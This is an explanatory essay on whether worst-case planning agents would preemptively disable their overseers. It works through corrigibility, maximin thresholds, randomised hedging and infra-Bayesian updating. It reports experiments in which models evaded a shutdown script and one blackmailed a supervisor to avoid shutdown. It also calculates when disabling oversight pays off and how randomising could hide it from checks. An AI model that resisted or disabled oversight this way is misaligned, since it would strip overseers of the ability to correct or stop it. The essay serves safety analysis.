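# Would an AI agent that plans for the worst case disable its overseers in advance?

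## What is a worst-case planning agent, and what would it mean for it to preempt its overseers?

A worst-case planning agent is an artificial agent that judges each available plan by its worst possible result and carries out the plan whose worst result is least bad. Most theories of artificial agents instead start from expected-utility maximisation, in which the agent weights every possible result by its probability and picks the plan with the best average. The two rules often pick the same plan, but they pick different ones when the agent has no trustworthy probabilities for the things that might go wrong. From the agent's point of view, one of those things is that the people in charge of it stop it or change it.

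An overseer is any person or system that can correct, override or shut down the agent. Correcting the agent means changing its goals, instructions or code. Overseers need these powers because designers rarely specify a goal perfectly at the first attempt. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explained why an agent might not cooperate. An agent that maximises a utility function U will usually score lower on U if its programmers replace U with something else, so it has reason to resist the replacement, even if it understands that they meant to give it a different goal all along.

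Soares and colleagues gave the name corrigibility to the opposite disposition. On their definition a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, so they used it as a test case and asked for a utility function with five properties:

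1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to cause others to press it.
4. It gives the agent reason to build sub-agents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

They knew of no function that had all five. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) credits the philosopher Elliott Thornley with a shorter version of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, tries neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

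### Maximin and credal sets

The economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed the standard illustration of choice without probabilities in 1961. Each of two urns holds 100 balls, some red and some black. Urn A holds 50 of each, and the subject doesn't know the mix in urn B. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People tend to be indifferent between red and black within an urn, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black from B is less than 50% likely. The same reasoning puts red from B below 50%, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

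Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, explained the pattern by supposing that the subject has too little information to settle on one probability distribution. The subject keeps a whole set of them and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. Such a set, in which every distribution is admissible and none carries more weight than another, is a credal set. The uncertainty it represents goes by the name of Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity. The decision rule is maximin: for a credal set C and a utility function U, the value of a plan π is

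$$V(\pi) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

and the agent picks the plan with the highest V.

In a hypothetical variant of the bet, the two rules lead to different choices. Suppose the agent learns that urn B holds between 40 and 60 black balls, and the prize for drawing black from urn B rises to 120 dollars. An expected-utility maximiser that estimates 50 black balls values this bet at 60 dollars and takes it over the bet on urn A, which is worth 50. A maximin agent assumes 40 black balls, values the bet at 48 dollars and stays with urn A. If urn B actually holds 50 black balls, that choice costs the maximin agent 10 dollars on average.

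Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are routine consistency requirements. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. The fifth, uncertainty aversion, requires that a random mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. A mixture can be better because it hedges. If the agent knows nothing about urn B, it values a bet on red and a bet on black at 0 each. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, it wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it values the coin toss at 50.

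The theorem derives the set C from preferences an agent already has, but someone building an agent must choose C. The axioms don't determine whether C should include an overseer who means harm.

### Three strengths of worst-case planning

In the most extreme form of worst-case planning, an agent judges each plan by its worst conceivable outcome, however unlikely. It would value even the bet on urn A at 0, because a losing draw is conceivable. Nearly every real-world plan could conceivably end in disaster, so such an agent has trouble telling good plans from bad ones.

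Planning over a credal set is milder, to a degree that depends on the size of the set. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, with a single number that adjusts its pessimism by making the set larger or smaller. Maximin is the same as expected-utility maximisation when the set contains only one distribution, but if the set contains every distribution, the agent is again guarding against everything conceivable.

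Another version puts ordinary probabilities on several credal sets, values a plan by its worst case within each, and averages the results. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision for agents whose models cannot contain the whole world, works this way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can combine hypotheses with or without weights, and the choice makes a large difference. In the earlier 120-dollar bet, suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that urn B holds 50 black balls and 10% likely that someone has tampered with the urn in an unknown way. The worst tampering leaves no black balls, so the bet is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54, and the agent takes it. At a 25% chance of tampering, the bet is worth 45 and the agent declines. If the agent combined the two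 hypotheses without weights, the possibility of tampering would reduce the bet's value to 0, however far-fetched it was.

For a single choice, the weighted version is equivalent to planning over a narrower credal set. For example, a 10% chance of unknown tampering means the chance of drawing black is somewhere between 45% and 55%. The weights matter more when the agent chooses repeatedly, because evidence can change them.

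### Why anyone would build one

The most obvious appeal of maximin planning is its guarantee that a plan will deliver, in expectation, at least the value the agent assigns to it, provided the true distribution lies in the credal set. Designers of control systems have long wanted such guarantees. In a robust Markov decision process, one of their standard models, the planner has a set of possible rules for how the system responds to its actions and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across those rules.

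Aryal and colleagues give a reason to plan for the worst case that is specific to agents acting in the real world. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learning hold only if the agent's hypotheses include the true environment or something close enough to it. But the real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no hypothesis class that a computer could handle will include it. A Bayesian learner can then become confidently wrong. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, their agent had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall against the best possible policy) than classical learners. But the tests used stateless problems, in which an action in one round doesn't affect the next, so the agent had no irreversible action available comparable to disabling an overseer.

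Cohen and Hutter were more directly concerned with safety. Designers can't list every bad outcome in a complicated environment, so they can't program an agent to avoid them all. Pessimism is a way to be careful about the failures nobody has thought of. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, likewise counts pessimism about ambiguity among the features safety researchers might want from future machine-learning methods.

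### Wyeth's conjecture

Wyeth has also conjectured that pessimism might be the right policy for agents that nobody designed to be pessimistic. These agents use the universal prior, a single probability distribution that mixes all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. An agent with this prior has no credal set and could maximise expected utility, but Wyeth suggests that if its computing power is limited, it should plan much as if it expected the worst.

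A known theorem shows that an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time when its inputs come from the universal distribution, which gives more probability to inputs with shorter descriptions. The worst input of each size has a short description, namely "the input on which this algorithm runs longest". Its share of the probability therefore does not shrink as inputs grow, and that share is enough to raise the average to the same order as the worst case. Something similar may hold for plans, because the environments that would defeat a given planner may be easy to describe once the planner is known.

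That remains a conjecture. Wyeth worked on a weak form of it on and off for a few months and wrote notes that roughly prove most of a result for computable planners, then set the project aside and looked for someone to take it over. None of Wyeth's posts between July 2025 and August 2026 has a title indicating a finished version. The analogy also has a gap, because the running-time theorem ignores constant factors, and a constant too small to matter for asymptotic running time could determine whether an agent should take a particular risk seriously.

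A related result is more firmly established but supports a weaker conclusion. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that some programs in the universal mixture stop producing predictions, and that no algorithm can filter them all out. The agent's probabilities for its next observation can then add up to less than one. Suppose it gives 0.4 to red and 0.4 to black, with 0.2 missing. One tradition interprets the missing 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, so that any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6 is admissible. They show that the Choquet integral, a standard way of computing expected utility from such incomplete probabilities, gives the lowest expected utility over the set of admissible probability distributions, called the credal set. A bet that pays 100 on red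 and nothing otherwise is then worth 40. But they say explicitly that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. One could instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which in this case would value the bet at 50.

### Acting first, and against whom

The model in *Corrigibility* has three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, then acts again. An agent can refuse an order in the last step, but it preempts its overseers in the first, by acting before anyone has ordered an intervention so that the intervention cannot happen or cannot work. Soares and colleagues mention disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking access to the button, manipulating the programmers into not pressing it, and building new agents that have no button. An agent could obey every order it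 received and still be incorrigible, because it had made sure that no shutdown order would arrive. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem has separate conditions for complying with shutdown requests and for not preventing them.

Thorstad discusses two experiments that illustrate this distinction. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time, which is resistance to a shutdown already announced. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it used evidence of an affair to blackmail him into cancelling. This is closer to preemption, although the supervisor had already planned the shutdown.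 Neither experiment involved an agent built to plan for the worst. Thorstad also notes that in a follow-up to the maths test on three leading models, clearer instructions removed the resistance.

The kind of overseer the agent is guarding against also matters. A mistaken overseer wants the work to go well but stops it in error, and would make fewer such errors with better information. A hostile overseer intervenes to do damage, and better information might only help them do it more effectively. The hostile party could be someone other than the person who normally controls the off switch. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers adversaries who hack an agent, and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after the hack.

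The agent's utility function, U, may not distinguish correction from sabotage. If U is flawed and the programmers replace it with something better, the result can score as badly by U as sabotage would. Maximin can blur the distinction further, because the agent evaluates each plan as though an imagined adversary, whom infra-Bayesian theorists call Murphy, had picked the worst admissible distribution. Murphy is a device for computing a minimum, so an agent can use it without believing that its actual overseer is malicious. But the minimum can come from an honest overseer's possible mistakes as well as from malice.

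Suppose uninterrupted work is worth 10 to an agent. Disabling its overseer beforehand takes some effort and leaves 9, while a hostile intervention leaves 0. An agent certain that nobody will interfere leaves the overseer alone and keeps its 10. Soares and colleagues proved that an ordinary expected-utility maximiser will also accept a loss to make a press of its shutdown button less likely, if shutdown is worth little enough to it. But that agent weights the 0 by its probability, whereas a worst-case planner may give it full weight even when it is improbable. Does counting hostile intervention among the things to guard against give a worst-case planner a motive to act first?

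## When does planning for the worst case favour disabling the overseer?

A worst-case planner has a motive to disable its overseer in advance when it can't rule out a sizeable chance that the overseer is hostile, but can rule out a sizeable chance that the attempt would go wrong. If the planner is equally unsure about both, the motive may disappear.

No published work appears to make this argument about maximin agents and their overseers. The version below combines Gilboa and Schmeidler's decision rule with the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues, with illustrative numbers. The nearest precedent comes from online discussion of infra-Bayesianism, where a reader worried that a maximin agent might burn energy just to keep Murphy, the imagined adversary it plans against, from using it.

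### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the overseer, if left in place, carries out a hostile intervention. Uninterrupted work is worth 10 to the agent and a hostile intervention leaves it with 0, so leaving the overseer alone is worth 10(1 − p). Disabling the overseer is worth 9 whatever p is, assuming for the moment that the attempt always succeeds. The two options are equally good when p is 10%.

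Disabling the overseer is worth 9. An expected-utility maximiser that puts p at 5% values leaving the overseer alone at 9.5, so it doesn't disable it. A maximin agent with too little information to settle on one figure might treat every p from 1% to 15% as possible. It plans for the worst case, 15%, where leaving the overseer alone is worth 8.5, so it disables the overseer. An expected-utility maximiser that used the midpoint of the same range, 8%, would value leaving the overseer alone at 9.2 and would not disable it.

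Murphy can choose only the probability, so the maximin agent compares 9 with 8.5. The most extreme kind of agent judges each plan by its worst conceivable outcome. It compares 9 with 0, so it would disable its overseer even if the chance of hostility were one in a billion.

The same comparison works for other numbers. Let W be the value of uninterrupted work, L the value left after a hostile intervention, and c the cost of disabling the overseer. Let p̄ be the upper probability of hostility, meaning the highest p in the credal set. In the worst case, leaving is worth W − p̄(W − L) and disabling is worth W − c, so the agent disables the overseer when

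$$\bar{p} > \frac{c}{W - L}$$

Planning for the worst case favours disabling the overseer only if the upper probability of hostility exceeds the loss from disabling it divided by the amount at stake. In the example, this threshold is 1/10.

The lower end of the range doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that considers anything from 1% to 15% possible therefore makes the same choice as one that considers only 14% to 15% possible, or an expected-utility maximiser that is certain the figure is 15%. Even if the agent waits for evidence, evidence in the overseer's favour matters only if it lowers the top of the range.

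The threshold falls as the stakes rise. If a hostile intervention cut the work short and left the agent with 8, only 2 would be at stake and the threshold would be 50%. If a hostile overseer could also undo past work and leave the agent with −90, the threshold would be 1%.

The agent's loss from disabling its overseers matters just as much, and the agent will look for the method with the smallest loss. Soares and colleagues listed several methods, from disabling the shutdown code to manipulating the programmers. If one of them involved a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, the threshold would again be 1%. An agent that becomes more skilled at getting round its overseers can therefore gain a motive to disable them without thinking any worse of them.

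Two features of the example make disabling look more attractive than it might otherwise. One is that the agent has only two options. Suppose it could also store its finished work where a hostile overseer couldn't destroy it. This would reduce its payoff by 0.2 if there were no hostile intervention, but leave it with 5 instead of 0 if there were. With a 15% chance of hostility, this precaution is worth 0.85 × 9.8 + 0.15 × 5 = 9.08, slightly more than disabling, so the agent would store its work and leave the overseer in control.

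The other is the choice of maximin over other cautious rules. Minimax regret, a well-known alternative, picks the plan whose largest possible shortfall against the best plan is smallest. If p is 15%, leaving the overseer alone falls short by 0.5. If p is 1%, disabling it falls short by 0.9, because leaving it alone would have been worth 9.9. A minimax-regret agent therefore leaves the overseer alone, whereas a maximin agent with the same range of probabilities disables it. When the range includes the 10% threshold, the minimax-regret agent's choice depends on the range's midpoint, so evidence that lowers either end favours leaving the overseer alone.

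### When disabling the overseer can go wrong

Real attempts to disable an overseer can fail. The shutdown system might have a backup the agent doesn't know about, or someone might notice and stop the attempt. Let q be the probability that an attempt fails and leaves the agent with 0, so that disabling is worth 9(1 − q). If the agent considers any q up to 20% possible, the worst case is 20%, and disabling is worth 7.2. Leaving the overseer alone is still worth 8.5, so the agent now does that.

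The switch comes where 9(1 − q) equals 8.5, which is at a failure probability of about 5.6%. An agent that can't rule out a failure rate higher than that will not make the attempt. The threshold for hostility rises accordingly. Writing q̄ for the highest admissible q, the agent disables its overseer only when

$$10\bar{p} > 1 + 9\bar{q}$$

With q̄ at 20%, the upper probability of hostility has to exceed 28%, compared with 10% when disabling was certain to work.

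A failed attempt may also provoke retaliation. People who discover that an agent has tried to disable them have good reason to shut it down, replace its goals or undo its work, which could leave it worse off than the intervention it was guarding against. If a failed attempt left the agent with −10, disabling would be worth 9 − 19q, and a failure probability of 2.6% would be enough to deter it. Retaliation could also follow a successful attempt if other people found out later.

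An honest overseer has as much reason to respond this way as a hostile one. Evidence that the overseer means well therefore makes it safer to leave the overseer alone, without making it any safer to try to disable the overseer.

### Which events Murphy controls

The agent's choice can change with its credal set even when its utilities and decision rule stay the same. In the following cases, a hostile intervention and a failed attempt to disable the overseer each give the agent a utility of 0.

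| Admissible chance of hostility | Admissible chance that disabling fails | Worst-case value of leaving | Worst-case value of disabling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 9.5 | 9 | Leave |
| 1–15% | 0% | 8.5 | 9 | Disable |
| 1–15% | 0–20% | 8.5 | 7.2 | Leave |
| 0–100% | 0–20% | 0 | 7.2 | Disable |
| 0–100% | 0–100% | 0 | 0 | Tie |

In the last case the agent is totally ignorant about both options. Maximin ranks them equally, so the agent's choice depends on how its designers told it to break ties. Small changes to the outcomes would remove the tie. The agent would leave the overseer alone if a failed attempt left it with −1, and would disable the overseer if a failed attempt left it with 1. The probability of failure would make no difference.

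Maximin alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent disables its overseer. Much depends on which risks its designers thought to include. In the implementation by Aryal and colleagues, the agent pools hypotheses under Knightian uncertainty into one unweighted set. Adding a hypothesis to this set can lower a plan's worst-case value but never raise it. In the example, a hypothesis about hostile overseers lowers only the worst-case value of leaving them in place, and a hypothesis about failed attempts to disable them lowers only the worst-case value of trying.

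An agent would be biased towards disabling its overseers if its designers listed everything that people might do to it, but trusted its predictions about the effects of its own actions. Designers could easily make this mistake, because an agent can often test what its actions do, while people's intentions are harder to check.

Making an agent more pessimistic doesn't always make it more inclined to disable its overseer. Suppose its best estimate is that the overseer has a 5% chance of being hostile and that disabling always works. It trusts this estimate only partly, so its credal set contains every mixture that gives the estimate 80% of the weight and any distribution the other 20%. In the worst case, that 20% adds nothing to the value of either plan. Leaving the overseer alone is then worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6 and disabling it is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the agent leaves it alone, as it would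 if it trusted the estimate completely. The same is true at any level of distrust below 100%, because distrust reduces both values in the same proportion.

That result relies on the two plans having equally bad worst outcomes. If a hostile overseer could reduce the agent's outcome to −90 at worst, while nothing worse than 0 could happen after disabling, 1% distrust would be enough to reverse the choice. Leaving the overseer in place would be worth about 8.5 and disabling it about 8.9. A designer might have trouble justifying the assumption that nothing worse than 0 could happen after disabling, since disabling the overseer may also remove protection for the agent's work against other people.

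The answer is more complicated if the agent can randomise. Suppose it considers two situations possible. In one, an intruder has partly taken over the oversight system, so there is a 15% chance that the system is hostile, and disabling it is certain to work. In the other, the system is well run, so there is only a 1% chance that it is hostile, and an attempt to disable it would fail 20% of the time.

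| | Compromised system | Well-run system | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 8.5 | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Disable the overseer | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Disable with probability 44% | 8.72 | 8.72 | 8.72 |

If the agent has to choose one plan, it leaves the overseer alone. If it can randomise, and Murphy has to choose between the two possibilities before it does, it does better by disabling the overseer with a probability of about 44%. This is a hedge, like the coin toss in Ellsberg's urn example, and it works because each plan does badly in a different situation. If Murphy could combine a 15% chance of hostility with a 20% chance of failure, randomising would gain the agent nothing and it would always leave the overseer alone.

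If a designer checks only which of the two definite plans an agent chooses, the agent could therefore still disable its overseer nearly half the time.

### Comparison with the ordinary argument for self-preservation

An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without being pessimistic. Thorstad presents the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the usual argument, which is that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals. Self-preservation is one of them, because most tasks go better if the agent is still running. Avoiding shutdown is a form of self-preservation, so an agent is likely to avoid shutdown under many different final goals.

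*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts this argument into a simple model. A robot can carry out an action immediately, bypassing human oversight; propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot treats the human's decision as a random event unrelated to whether the action is good. If the action is worth 10, switching off is worth 0, and the human allows the action 99% of the time, then waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot does better by acting immediately. Waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off, because its value is an average of theirs. This is true even though the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. The incentive can reverse if the robot is unsure what the human wants and treats the decision as information about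 it.

The agent loses no utility by bypassing the human in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a utility loss from disabling the off switch as a possible extension for future work. Without that loss, planning for the worst case adds little incentive to disable the overseer, because an expected-utility maximiser that treats its overseer as a random hazard will disable it at any probability of interference above zero.

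In the running example, disabling the overseer lowers the agent's utility by 1, which gives an expected-utility maximiser a reason to tolerate some risk. It disables the overseer when its estimate of p exceeds 10%, while a maximin agent does so when its upper probability, the highest p it admits, exceeds 10%. If disabling is certain to work, pessimism changes the decision only when the estimate is below 10% and the upper probability is above it, for example when they are 5% and 15%.

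A worst-case planner and an expected-utility maximiser would probably both disable an overseer who intervenes often. Suppose an agent values an uninterrupted run at 10 and any interruption at 0, even a well-meant one. If it expects an interruption 20% of the time, leaving the overseer alone has an expected value of 8, so an expected-utility maximiser would disable the overseer if doing so were worth more than 8. Pessimism therefore adds the most danger for overseers who rarely intervene, since an expected-utility maximiser would have left them alone.

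Pessimism also changes what the agent does when it knows little about a new overseer. An expected-utility maximiser still has to settle on one probability that the overseer is hostile, and it might reasonably choose a low one. A maximin agent may have to allow for a wide range of probabilities, and it acts on the highest, so it could disable an overseer that has done nothing suspicious.

Thorstad's objection to the ordinary argument also applies here. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for human preferences, so avoiding shutdown could help with one goal without helping with all of them together. In the running example, respect for human preferences would increase the loss from disabling the overseer. If that loss rose from 1 to 4, the threshold would rise to 40%, and an upper probability of 15% would no longer justify disabling. But a wide enough credal set can still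 justify it. If disabling is certain to work, an agent that can't rule out a 100% chance of hostility will disable the overseer whenever the loss from doing so is smaller than what is at stake.

Thorstad also argues that agents that avoid shutdown in ordinary situations might not avoid it when their own actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, because a catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the goals they might have. A worst-case planner could be especially sensitive to the risk of causing a catastrophe if its credal set allowed for errors in its own judgement.

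Planning for the worst case sometimes favours leaving the overseer alone. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser estimates a 15% chance of hostility and a 2% chance that disabling would fail. It values disabling at 8.82 and leaving at 8.5, so it disables the overseer. A maximin agent that shares these estimates but can't rule out a failure rate as high as 20% values disabling at only 7.2. It leaves the overseer alone if the highest chance of hostility it considers possible is below 28%.

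This affects how people might defend an off switch. To deter the expected-utility maximiser, they would have to convince it that an attempt to disable the switch has more than a 5.6% chance of failing. A maximin agent whose upper probability of hostility is 15% would hold back if it merely couldn't rule out a chance of failure above 5.6%. Backups that this agent can't inspect might therefore deter it, even if they would rarely work.

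## What does an infra-Bayesian agent do about an overseer that might be hostile?

An infra-Bayesian agent disables a possibly hostile overseer when it gives hostility enough weight and expects disabling the overseer to help. If it expects that nothing would help, it ignores the possibility of hostility and continues its work. The maximin agents considered so far had a single credal set and acted on the highest chance of hostility in it. An infra-Bayesian agent has many credal sets with a weight on each, so it can plan for the worst case and still treat a hostile overseer as unlikely.

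### Hypotheses that leave some things open

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in a series of online posts in 2020. In an interview with Daniel Filan on his AI safety podcast, AXRP, Kosoy explained the basic idea using an infinite sequence of bits. Suppose an agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, so it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. The odd bits can then follow any pattern, including one that no computer could produce.

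An agent can only work with distributions it can compute, so all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses have low computational complexity. Kosoy therefore described Bayesian agents as dogmatically certain that the world has low complexity too. An infra-Bayesian agent needs to assume only that some features of the world do.

Each hypothesis is a convex set, which means it includes every average of its members. If an agent thinks a 5% chance and a 15% chance of hostility are both possible, and has no view about which is more likely, it should also think 10% is possible. Including the averages doesn't change any decisions, because the average of two values is never lower than both.

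The agent also gives each hypothesis a prior probability. If hypothesis i is the credal set C_i and has weight w_i, the value of a plan π is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{P \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

Murphy picks the worst distribution within each hypothesis but can't change the weights.

### A meteor that might kill the agent

A reader of the original posts imagined an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might smash through the ceiling and kill it at any time, and wanted the agent to be able to ignore the meteor. Appel replied that something similar already happens. Suppose the agent gives 95% weight to the machines behaving normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including the meteor. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whatever the agent does, so that hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of every plan and can't affect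 the choice. A meteor that brought everlasting bliss whatever the agent did wouldn't affect the choice either.

Another reader objected that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, would be worth something even if the meteor was coming, so a maximin agent would spend a lot of its time on them. Appel agreed that this was true for an agent with full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor. But an agent that gives the meteor hypothesis a small weight will change its behaviour only if it gives up very little by doing so, as when it calls its parents.

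For example, suppose that a day of gambling is worth 10 without a meteor and 0 with one, while a day of goodbyes is worth 2 either way. With a 5% weight on the meteor hypothesis, the agent values gambling at 9.5, so it gambles. Without weights, it values gambling at 0, so it spends the day on goodbyes. Now suppose the agent could call its parents before gambling, which would lower the value of a normal day by 0.01 but raise the value of a day with a meteor to 1. The weighted agent would value calling and then gambling at 0.95 × 9.99 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.54, so it would make the call.

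### Applying the argument to an overseer

The arithmetic from the meteor discussion also applies to overseers, though that discussion didn't mention them. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a hypothesis under which the overseer might do anything, and the remaining weight to one under which nobody interferes. Murphy always picks a hostile intervention under the first hypothesis, so leaving the overseer alone is worth 0 under that hypothesis and 10 under the second, or 10(1 − w) overall.

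If disabling the overseer is certain to work, it is worth 9 under both hypotheses. The agent then disables the overseer when w is greater than 0.1, or greater than 0.01 if doing so loses the agent only 0.1. These thresholds are the same as for a maximin agent whose upper probability of hostility is w. Like the phone call, an easy way to disable the overseer can be worth using even if the agent thinks the danger is remote.

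If nothing works against a hostile overseer, disabling is worth 0 under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second, or 9(1 − w) overall. For any w below 1, that is less than the 10(1 − w) from not disabling, so the agent never disables the overseer.

| Weight on the hostile hypothesis | Value of leaving | Value of disabling if it works | Value of disabling if it can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 9 | 8.55 |
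| 15% | 8.5 | 9 | 7.65 |
| Hypotheses joined without weights | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Without weights, the agent disables the overseer whenever that would work. If it can't work, disabling the overseer and leaving it alone tie. Weights break this tie in favor of leaving the overseer alone, because disabling it would waste effort under the hypothesis that nobody interferes.

In an intermediate case, where disabling a hostile overseer saved only part of the work and left the agent with 1, the threshold for w would be 50%.

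Appel did a similar calculation in reply to the reader who worried about agents burning energy to keep it from Murphy. An agent could have a hypothesis under which more available energy can make things worse. It would compare the gain from burning energy under that hypothesis with the loss from burning it in a normal world, multiplying each by the weight of its hypothesis. With enough weight on the normal world, the agent would act normally. If we replace burning energy with disabling the overseer, the gain is 9 and the loss is 1, which again gives a threshold of 10%.

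Hypotheses under which the agent is doomed whatever it does don't favor either option, but they can still affect the outcome by taking weight away from the others. Suppose the agent puts 90% of its weight on being doomed, 8% on nobody interfering, and 2% on a hostile overseer that it could stop. Leaving the overseer alone is worth 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, and disabling it is worth 0.08 × 9 + 0.02 × 9 = 0.9. The agent therefore disables the overseer, even though it puts only 2% on the one hypothesis under which this helps.

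### What the agent does after an inspection

An agent that makes observations between its choices needs a way to update its hypotheses. The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set separately, but this can make the agent abandon a good plan.

Suppose the agent has one hypothesis that covers two kinds of overseer. An honest overseer inspects the agent in 90% of runs and does no harm. A hostile overseer manages to inspect it in only 5% of runs but sabotages the work each time. Without an inspection, the agent gets 10 with either overseer. When an inspection begins, the agent can disable the overseer and keep 9.

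| Plan | Honest overseer | Hostile overseer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone if inspected | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Disable the overseer if inspected | 9.1 | 9.95 | 9.1 |

The agent plans to leave the overseer alone, but then an inspection begins. Suppose the agent updates each distribution separately. Leaving the overseer alone is then worth 10 if the overseer is honest and 0 if it is hostile, while disabling it is worth 9 in both cases. Disabling now has the better worst case, so the agent disables its overseer, even though an inspection is 18 times as likely with an honest overseer as with a hostile one.

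Kosoy explained to Filan why this happens. The best plan may be a hedge that avoids doing too badly in any branch of the future, but an agent that updates in the obvious way forgets about every branch except the one it is in. Kosoy and Appel therefore replaced probability distributions with objects that contain two additional numbers. Aryal and colleagues describe a simplified version, called an affine measure or a-measure. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale and b is an offset. If f is the agent's return, the a-measure gives it the value

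$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

The scale reflects how likely the distribution made the observations so far, and the offset is the value the agent would have expected from the branches it has now ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of these a-measures that meets some technical conditions. The value of a plan is its lower expectation, the lowest value that any a-measure in the set gives it. To combine several infradistributions with weights, the agent takes the weighted average of every possible selection of one a-measure from each. To combine them without weights, as a Knightian mixture, it puts all their a-measures into one set.

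When the agent makes an observation, it changes each a-measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \mapsto \big(\lambda\mu L,\ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big)$$

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for others, and g is the agent's return over a whole history. In the example, the honest overseer's a-measure now has a scale of 0.9 and an offset of 1, because the agent had a 10% chance of getting 10 without an inspection. The hostile overseer's a-measure has a scale of 0.05 and an offset of 9.5. Leaving the overseer alone is worth 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 if the overseer is honest and 0.05 × 0 + 9.5 = 9.5 if it is hostile. The agent calculated the same values at the start, so it keeps to its plan.

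If the agent used only the scales, without the offset, it would disable the overseer, because the worst case would be 0 for leaving the overseer alone and 0.45 for disabling it.

Finally, the agent shifts and rescales all the a-measures so that a guaranteed return of 0 has a value of 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 has a value of 1. The honest overseer's a-measure then has a scale of 1 and no offset, while the hostile overseer's has a scale of 1/18. Shifting and rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans. If the agent had only one a-measure to begin with, the whole procedure would be the same as ordinary Bayesian updating.

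The update keeps the agent's choices consistent with its original plan, whether or not that plan was safe for the overseer. If a hostile overseer could inspect the agent in 20% of runs, leaving the overseer alone would have a worst case of 8, and disabling it would still have a worst case of 9.1. So the agent would plan to disable any overseer that inspected it, and the update would make it carry out that plan. In the original example, an agent that could randomise would do best to disable the overseer in about 37% of inspections, and it would keep to that plan too.

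Kosoy also pointed out that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in branches that didn't happen. Suppose that a run without an inspection was worth only 1, with everything else as in the original example. Once an inspection began, leaving the overseer alone would have a worst-case value of 0.95 and disabling it 1.4, so the agent would disable it. The inspection and the possible outcomes of each choice would be the same as before. Anyone predicting how the agent will treat its overseer therefore has to know what would have happened without the inspection.

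### Is Murphy too hostile?

Some readers of the original posts thought infra-Bayesian agents would be paranoid. One imagined an agent that understood most of physics but didn't understand one fundamental particle. If an insecure computer processed data from an experiment on that particle, the agent would assume the computer was now running a hostile superintelligence, and the agent might blow up the laboratory. Another reader pointed out that when people choose a plan, they don't judge it by how well it would work if they had a stroke in the next few seconds.

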